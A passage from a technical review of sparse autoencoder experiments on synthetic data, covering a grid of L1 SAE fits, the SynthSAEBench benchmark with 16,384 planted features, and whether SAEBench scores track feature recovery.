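The reconstructions explained more than 99.8% of the variance in every cell, since the largest average squared error was about 0.011 and the samples have an average squared length of roughly 10 to 19, depending on γ. But the median feature's best cosine was only between 0.47 and 0.73, and the share of latents active on a sample was 10 to 28 times the share of features active in it. Plascencia calls this combination a diffuse phase.

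The table shows the cells with γ = 0.5, where about six features are active on average. The last column is the published density multiplied by the number of latents.

| Latents | λ | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 | Active latents per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 80 |
| 256 | 0.0003 | 0.51 | 9.6 | 75 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 78 |
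| 256 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 115 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 122 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 34.3 | 120 |

The SAEs did learn something about the features, since the best of 256 random latents in 64 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.35 with a given feature. But they used more active latents than there are dimensions, and almost any set of that many directions can easily give good reconstruction. The counts of active latents may exaggerate the density somewhat, because they include any activation above 0.00000001. Counting only activations above 0.1, say, would show how many latents contribute much to the reconstruction.

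Across all 200 fits, 215 of a possible 51,200 features had a latent of their own above 0.95. About 85% of these matches came from the one cell with 512 latents. Plascencia concludes that no latent came close to any feature, which is too strong, because 44 of the fits had at least one match.

Doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 at λ = 0.001 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, more than any change in nesting or penalty did. Having more latents to match against can't explain the improvement, since this raises the chance level only from about 0.35 to 0.37. But the penalty had a larger effect on the median cosine, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across the five values of λ.

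### Longer training and the full grid

To check for undertraining, Plascencia trained the 20 SAEs at λ = 0.003, the best setting with 256 latents, for another 200,000 updates. The median best cosine went from 0.727 to 0.729, and the number of features above 0.90 stayed at about 23. Undertraining is therefore unlikely to explain the results in this cell, but the check doesn't cover the others.

Plascencia then retrained the same cell with minibatches of 4,096 samples. The median best cosine levelled off at 0.739 after about 60,000 steps, so the full-data updates weren't causing the failure. Minibatch training was 64 times as fast, taking under ten minutes for all 20 seeds instead of about ten hours.

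This made it feasible to run the whole grid, which took 29.5 GPU-hours for 3,300 fits. Again there were no full recoveries and no merges. A third of these fits had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features, which leaves 2,200 fits that could test full recovery. The highest average share of matched features in any cell was 4.6%, or about 12 features, with 512 latents. Finishing the remaining cells under the exact protocol would take about 1,400 GPU-hours for the two larger dictionary sizes alone.

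All these fits used the same 256 directions. The agreement between seeds shows that the outcome doesn't depend much on where training starts, but it isn't evidence about other random dictionaries.

### Nesting also makes the children rare

Nesting had surprisingly little effect. At λ = 0.01, the median best cosine was 0.58 with no pairs nested, 0.58 with half the pairs nested, and 0.47 with every pair nested. In the minibatch grid, the best cells with no nesting and with full nesting matched almost the same share of features.

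γ changes more than the dependence between features, so this result doesn't show that nesting is harmless. Plascencia points out that a nested child is also 32 times rarer than an ordinary feature. It appears in about 256 of the training samples, compared with about 8,192 for its parent, so it should be harder to learn. But full nesting also reduces the average number of active features from 8 to 4.1 and the compressed-sensing ratio from 0.43 to 0.27, which should make the other features easier to learn. These effects could partly cancel each other out.

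Plascencia proposes a control with matched frequencies. One version would keep all features independent but make the same number of them as rare as nested children. Any remaining difference between this dataset and the nested one would come from the nesting.

Merging also lowers the loss very little when children are rare. A merged latent lowers the penalty only when parent and child occur together, which happens in one sample in 1,024 for each pair. With all 128 pairs nested and λ at 0.01, merging every pair would lower the average loss by less than 0.001. An experiment on merging could make children more common, so that a failure to merge would be more informative.

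### Trained SAEs and theoretical optima

The agenda's two-feature proof assumes that each sample gets the best possible sparse code for the dictionary. An SAE computes its codes with an encoder, so the absence of merges doesn't show that training failed to reach the minimum of the SAE's loss. Plascencia acknowledges this and lists other possible reasons for the difference, including the larger number of features, the finite dataset and the path training took.

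The compressed-sensing theorem Levine quotes also gives no guarantee for these data. For a known dictionary, it guarantees that L1 minimisation recovers every code with at most s active features if the dictionary changes the squared length of every vector with up to 2s active features by less than about 71%. With eight active features, the condition must hold for every combination of 16 directions. In 64 dimensions, 16 random directions typically stretch some vector's squared length by a factor of about 2, so the condition fails. L1 minimisation may still recover most codes, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

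The one-step encoder's weakness, described earlier, could explain much of the gap between theory and training. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that practical identifiability theory covers only the sparse-coding solutions that such an encoder can't learn.

A rough calculation shows how this could produce a diffuse phase. At γ = 0.5, the coefficients in a sample add up to about 9, so the planted dictionary with perfect codes would have a loss of about 0.09 at λ = 0.01. But if each latent's encoder direction is its feature, overlap with the other active features changes each activation by about 0.43. These errors would add about 0.56 to the loss, even if no latent activated by mistake.

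A dense code can have a lower loss than the sparse code without using the planted directions. An SAE with 256 random latents can reconstruct a sample almost exactly by activating about half of them, with a total activation of about 24 and a loss of 0.24. By this estimate, the sparse code has the lower loss only when λ is above about 0.04, four times the largest penalty in the grid.

The figure of 0.04 is approximate, because training could find a better encoder than the one assumed here, or a dense code with less total activation. Still, it suggests that the dense solution may have had the lower loss, so the trained SAEs may not have been stuck in a bad local minimum. The four-feature absorption test avoided this problem because its features were at right angles, so a one-step encoder could compute their coefficients exactly. That may be why a penalty listed as only 0.00003 was enough there.

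These results apply only to the plain L1 SAE. A TopK SAE with k set to 8 couldn't use 120 latents on a sample, so it couldn't reach this solution, though it could still learn wrong directions. Plascencia suggests testing Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs on the same data, which would take little compute with minibatches.

### How strong the penalties were

The 2022 experiment recovered nearly all its features with the same kind of SAE, so the penalties in this grid may have been too weak. Plascencia doesn't compare the two experiments' penalties, and the published values can't be compared directly because the losses are on different scales. As calculated earlier, the range that worked in 2022 corresponds to a λ of about 0.015 to 0.15 for a loss with no ½ in front of the squared error. Halving that loss to match the one used here halves the range to about 0.0075 to 0.075.

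The coefficients also have different sizes. Scaling every coefficient by s multiplies the squared error by s² but the total activation only by s, so λ has to be s times as large to have the same effect. Dividing λ by the mean coefficient removes this difference.

| Experiment | λ in this form of the loss | Mean coefficient | λ divided by mean coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, range that worked | 0.0075–0.075 | 0.5 | 0.015–0.15 |
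| O43, whole grid | 0.0001–0.01 | 1.5 | 0.00007–0.007 |

Because the loss includes a factor of ½, the penalty shrinks activations by λ instead of λ/2, so the ratio in the last column is the fraction by which the penalty shrinks a typical coefficient. The 2022 SAEs recovered their features with shrinkage of about 1.5% to 15%, while the strongest penalty in the O43 grid shrinks coefficients by only about 0.7%.

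The estimate based on encoder errors supports the same conclusion. Its threshold of 0.04, divided by the mean coefficient, is about 0.025, which is within the 2022 range and above every value in the grid.

But if the penalties were merely too weak, alignment should have kept improving as λ increased. It improved up to 0.003, but at 0.01 the median best cosine fell from 0.73 to 0.58, and the number of features above 0.90 fell from 23 to zero. Plascencia notes that the drop fits the known tendency of L1 penalties to shrink activations, but doesn't claim that shrinkage caused it. Direct shrinkage of less than 1% seems too small to cause it, especially since the 2022 SAEs tolerated far more.

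At λ = 0.01, the strongest penalty tested, about 48% of the latents were active on a typical sample. About half would be active at the start of training, when the directions are random and the biases are zero, so even this penalty was not yet producing sparse codes. Alignment might improve again once a penalty is strong enough to do that, or it might keep falling.

Matching the 2022 penalties would not guarantee recovery either. The O43 data are more crowded than the 2022 data, and overlap between features disturbs a simple encoder's activations about twice as much, relative to the size of the coefficients. Stronger penalties have not been tested on these data. Covering the 2022 range would mean raising λ to between about 0.02 and 0.2. With minibatch training, testing five penalties in that range at one nesting fraction and 256 latents would take less than an hour.

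## SynthSAEBench, a standard test with 16,384 features

Almost every experiment so far used its own generator, which is one reason their rankings of SAEs conflict. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer one fixed dataset that anyone can download. It combines superposition, correlation, unequal frequencies and trees of features. Training an SAE on it takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. They chose 16,384 features as a compromise, since generating 100 million samples takes about five minutes at that size and four hours with a million features.

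### Building one sample

The planted directions start out random in 768 dimensions, and 100 steps of gradient descent then reduce their overlaps. The generator makes each sample as follows:

1. Draw weakly correlated normal numbers, and switch on each feature whose number passes its threshold, as described earlier. For a frequency of 1%, the threshold is 2.33.
2. Give each active feature a coefficient from a normal distribution, with negative values set to zero. The average coefficient falls from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest.
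3. Switch off every child whose parent is absent.
4. If several children of one parent are still on, keep one at random.
5. Multiply each remaining child's coefficient by its parent's coefficient, and divide by the parent's average.
6. Add up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its coefficient, and add a small constant offset.

For example, suppose animal, dog and cat all pass their thresholds with coefficients of 6, 4.5 and 5, and animal's average is 5. Dog and cat exclude each other, and the random draw keeps dog. Dog's coefficient becomes 4.5 × 6/5, or 5.4, so this tree adds 6f_animal + 5.4f_dog to the sample.

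Feature frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, falling with the square root of a feature's rank, and are rescaled to run from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. The 10,880 most common features form 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children, so the four levels hold 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. The 5,504 rarest features belong to no tree. A sample has 34 active features on average, which gives a compressed-sensing ratio of about 0.27. That is three times the ratio in the 2022 experiment and about a quarter of the ratio for the 3,200 features in 100 dimensions.

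The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, to imitate the expected shortage of latents in SAEs trained on language models. An average sample has 34 active features, about 25 of which are among the 4,096 most common.

### Parents that are almost never alone

Switching off children makes them rarer than the settings specify, so the generator compensates by making them more likely to pass their thresholds. But much of the tree can't reach the specified frequencies. For example, the rarest root should occur in about 3.3% of samples and each of its four children in 1.3%. Only one child can be active at a time, so the root would have to occur in at least 5.2% of samples. The compensation gives each of these children an 89% chance of passing its threshold, so one of them is nearly always active when the root is.

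With all the published settings included in this calculation, an active root has an active child about 89% of the time, and active features on the next two levels have one at least about 98% of the time. A typical sample therefore has about eight chains, most of them four features long, plus four or five features from outside the trees. This adds up to 34, which matches the published L0.

Step 5 also makes the coefficients within a chain rise and fall together. The ratio of a child's coefficient to its parent's typically varies by only about 12%. The chains are therefore close to the case in which features always occur together in fixed proportion and no method can separate them. The main difference is that a parent appears with different children in different samples.

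As a result, a sparser dictionary than the planted one exists. The top three levels contain 2,688 features, but an SAE could cover most of their occurrences with 2,048 latents, each pointing along the sum of the features in one chain from a root to the third level. It would need one active latent per tree instead of three, and would lose only 1% to 2% of the squared length of these features' contribution. A low recovery score on these data therefore doesn't show that an SAE did badly at minimising its loss.

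### Results for five types of SAE

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each. These are the average scores at an L0 of 25, from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's documentation:

| SAE | MCC | F1 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
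| Standard (L1) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Matryoshka SAEs found the features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed best but had the lowest F1. The scores varied by less than 0.005 between seeds, so training noise can't explain the ranking.

The lead of the Matryoshka SAEs depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, their F1 was 0.86, against 0.82 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but BatchTopK had a slightly higher MCC (0.753 against 0.746). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the better F1 of some SAE types at this L0 to absorption, which reduces the number of latents a sample needs. Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0 because many of their latents almost never activated, even with an auxiliary loss that the team designed for these SAEs.

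The nested prefixes may also suit these trees unusually well, because the three short prefixes had 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, exactly the sizes of the top three levels. The team also tested trees with two children per feature and six levels below the root. With seven levels and only four prefixes, some parents must enter in the same prefix as their children. Matryoshka SAEs still had the best MCC and F1, so a close match between prefixes and levels isn't the only reason for their lead.

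### Precision, recall and supervised probes

Some of the tradeoff between recall and precision is unavoidable because it depends on how many latents are active. About 25 of the 4,096 most common features are present in an average sample. If an SAE's latents track these 4,096 features and 45 latents are active, at least 20 of the activations are false, so at most 56% can be correct. With 15 active latents, the SAE can detect at most 60% of the features present. An L0 of 25 avoids both limits, but the SAE can still activate the wrong latents.

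To find out how well the features can be detected, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe on labelled samples for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE, so overlap between features doesn't prevent a linear detector from working well. But the probes had two advantages besides the labels. Each was trained to detect a single feature, while an SAE has to reconstruct the whole sample. The team also chose each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, while an SAE latent counted as active at any value above zero.

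Weak false activations do seem to account for much of the gap. Bussmann reports an F1 of 0.989 on the same task, higher than the probes' score, with a method that AI agents found. After the SAE encodes a sample, the method measures how well each active latent's direction matches what the reconstruction would miss without that latent. It then switches off the latents that match too weakly, roughly a third of those active, without changing the dictionary.

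The method had not been tried on SAEs for language models when Chanin reported it, and it may work less well there. He had also asked an AI agent to improve SAEs on this benchmark. In the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, he suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimising for one synthetic model, and plans to build a set of models with different properties.

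### How matching pursuit benefits from interference

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso next varied the amount of superposition by placing the same number of features in 256 to 1,536 dimensions. All the SAEs used an L0 of 25. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the number of dimensions decreased, most types of SAE explained less of the variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, but their MCC and F1 fell.

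The earlier calculation for random dictionaries shows how this can happen. With 4,096 random latents in 25 groups, explained variance is about 12% in 1,536 dimensions, 22% in 768, and 52% in 256. It rises because a random direction is more likely to point near the remaining error when there are fewer dimensions. A method that searches for the best match at every step can use these chance overlaps even if its latents match no features.

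Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more powerful encoders in general may overfit in this way, which would explain why simple encoders are so hard to beat. The evidence is limited to matching pursuit. But Bussmann's refinement also makes the encoder more powerful, and it raised F1. Iterative sparse coding also outperformed a standard SAE in the small tests by O'Neill and colleagues. Reconstruction from interference may be a particular risk for methods that must greedily choose a fixed number of latents, with no penalty for poor choices.

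### Correlation, rarity and coefficient spread

Strengthening the random correlations had little effect. It slightly changed reconstruction and detection, as mentioned earlier, and had mixed effects on MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the effects of superposition and the trees probably outweigh those of the correlations.

The correlations were also very weak throughout. At the default setting, the normal draws for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, so two features that each occur in 1% of samples occur together about a third more often than by chance. The team varied the correlation setting from 0 to 0.25, but the generator shrinks the correlations when they would exceed what its formula allows. By a rough calculation, this limit takes effect at a setting of about 0.125, where typical correlations are about 0.08, and raising the setting further has no effect.

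The test of rank has a similar problem. Rank is the number of shared random factors from which the generator builds the correlations, and varying it from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. The typical size of the correlations grows with the square root of the rank, although the team says that rank changes only their pattern. But even at rank 100 the typical size was only about 0.056, up from about 0.006 at rank 1. Neither test shows how these SAEs handle strongly correlated features outside a tree.

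The ranking stayed much the same when the team made all the features rarer or more common and adjusted L0 to match. Varying the spread of the coefficients had a larger effect. The team gave every feature the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10, while the averages stayed between 4 and 5. MCC improved for every type of SAE, but F1 fell.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain that large coefficients make a feature's direction stand out, while small ones are hard to tell from interference. Two details of the generator probably also contribute. A wider spread of coefficients makes the proportions within each chain vary more, so parents and children become easier to separate. With a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the coefficients are also drawn negative and set to zero. The paper still counts a feature as present whenever it passes its threshold, so even a perfect SAE would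 miss about a third of the occurrences.

The standard L1 SAE had the best MCC at the widest spreads but the worst at the default setting. The team doesn't know why, but the reversal shows that the ranking depends on a setting that nobody has measured in a language model.

### Testing the scores used on language models

Researchers judge SAEs on language models by indirect scores. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, in *SAEBench*, collected eight such evaluations into a widely used suite. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin rebuilt three of them with planted features to find out whether SAEs that score well have also recovered the features:

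- **Sparse probing** measures how accurately a classifier can predict a property from only k latents, chosen because they are the most informative.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses a classifier for each of several categories, such as professions. Researchers switch off the N latents that matter most to one classifier, and measure how much more its accuracy falls than that of the others.
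- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which, for example, all the doctors are men. Researchers switch off the N latents most associated with gender, and measure how much of the accuracy lost to the bias returns on balanced data.

For sparse probing, Chanin built 92 tasks, such as predicting whether feature 1,347 is present or whether at least one of two features is. He used groups of four exclusive siblings for TPP and pairs of features from different trees for SCR. He applied the scores to 35 SAEs, covering the five types at seven values of L0, and calculated each score's rank correlation with MCC. A correlation of 1 means the score puts the SAEs in the same order as MCC, and −1 means the opposite order.

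| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best. As a control, Chanin tested properties that depended only on features outside the 4,096 most common, for which the SAEs presumably had no latents. A good score should show little correlation on these properties, and the correlations for sparse probing were between −0.41 and 0.23. However, sparse probing can't distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones on easy tasks. With 16 latents and single features, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

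TPP had no relation to MCC at N = 10, the standard setting. It also tracked MCC better on the control features than on the features the SAEs were supposed to represent.

At N = 10, SCR correlated fairly well with MCC, but the ideal SAE, whose latents are the 4,096 most common features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because it needs only one latent for each planted feature, so switching off ten latents also removes other features. At N = 500, better SAEs scored worse, possibly because the test removes about an eighth of the dictionary.

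TPP and SCR also fail on SAEs trained on a real language model. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and measured both scores during training. With N at 50 or more, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

He also repeated the planted tests on three versions of the dataset with different frequencies or coefficient spreads. At the standard setting, the correlation between SCR and MCC varied from 0.90 to −0.10. He considers this variation too large to be noise from the choice of tasks, but each version had only five trained SAEs. A rank correlation across five SAEs is typically about 0.5 above or below zero by chance, so this variation is much weaker evidence against SCR than the results from 35 SAEs.

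### Whether failure here predicts failure on a language model

In the lower-bound argument described earlier, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat SynthSAEBench as a best case for SAEs because its features really are single directions. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes the dataset as "intentionally designed" to be difficult. Both can be true, because data can satisfy the assumption about directions and still be hard. But the lower-bound argument works only if real activations are at least as hard in the other ways that matter.

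The trees may be an exception. If a language model's general features often occur without any of their specific ones, or vary in strength independently of them, parents and children would be easier to separate in the language model than in SynthSAEBench. MCC also rises when the coefficient spread is wider, so the default settings aren't the easiest for learning directions. An SAE could therefore do badly on this benchmark and better on a language model.

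Real activations may be harder in other ways. The team chose the amount of superposition by measuring each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature, which averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. This measure doesn't account for how many features are active at once. If Gemma had a billion features and about 200 were active at once (the number of latents suggested in *Sparse but Wrong*), its compressed-sensing ratio would be about 1.3, nearly five times that of SynthSAEBench.

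### How much agreement in rankings proves

The team's main evidence that the data are realistic is that SAEs behave on them much as they do on language models. They list five similarities:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs do badly despite good reconstruction.
- SAEs detect features less well than supervised probes.
- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
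- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

The last three would probably appear on many unrealistic datasets too. Probes trained on labels usually do better than methods without labels, and much of the tradeoff between precision and recall follows from counting alone. BatchTopK and JumpReLU also performed about equally when Korznikov and colleagues planted independent features that weren't arranged in trees.

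The two results on Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs are more informative, because those rankings could easily have come out differently. The Matryoshka ranking was reversed in the SynthSAEBench run by Korznikov and colleagues, described earlier, where Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest MMCS. With k set to 20, they scored 0.31, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK, a type that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test. Both teams used the same planted features, so the reversal must come from how they trained or scored the SAEs, which makes the ranking weak evidence about the data.

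The argument for SynthSAEBench's realism is also somewhat circular. It relies partly on agreement with results from *SAEBench*, but Chanin used SynthSAEBench to argue that two of the *SAEBench* scores, TPP and SCR, are unreliable. Agreement with those two scores should therefore count for little. Agreement with sparse probing still counts, since that score did well on planted features and improved steadily during training on Gemma.

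### Guessed settings and too few latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts in language models may not be single directions, and that real activations may contain "unknown unknowns" that they didn't think to model. They also don't know how many features a language model has, how strongly the features are correlated, or how deep their hierarchies go. Changing one setting at a time shows which results depend on a guessed value, but the true combination of settings could lie outside the range they tested.

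The recommended width makes poor scores harder to interpret. An SAE with 4,096 latents can have a separate latent for at most a quarter of the 16,384 features. MCC doesn't directly penalise this shortage, but training rewards hedging, where a latent mixes several features, so an SAE that minimises its error will not learn clean latents.

The trees give a rough idea of how much this lowers MCC. Among the 4,096 most common features, about 1,700 are parents with none of their four children in that group. When such a parent is active, one of its children nearly always is too. The latent with the lowest squared error therefore adds about a quarter of each child's direction to the parent's, which reduces its cosine with the parent to about 0.90. If every other latent were perfect, MCC would be about 0.96. In the comments on his post, Chanin doubts that SAEs with 4,096 latents can get above 0.87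 without a new kind of reconstruction loss.

The retuned BatchTopK run described earlier had as many latents as features but still reached an MCC of only 0.81, so a shortage of latents isn't the only obstacle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard mixing in narrow SAEs as the problem to solve. They want designs or training methods that keep latents from mixing features even when most features have no latent of their own. The resulting SAEs would have to have higher reconstruction error than SAEs with mixed latents.
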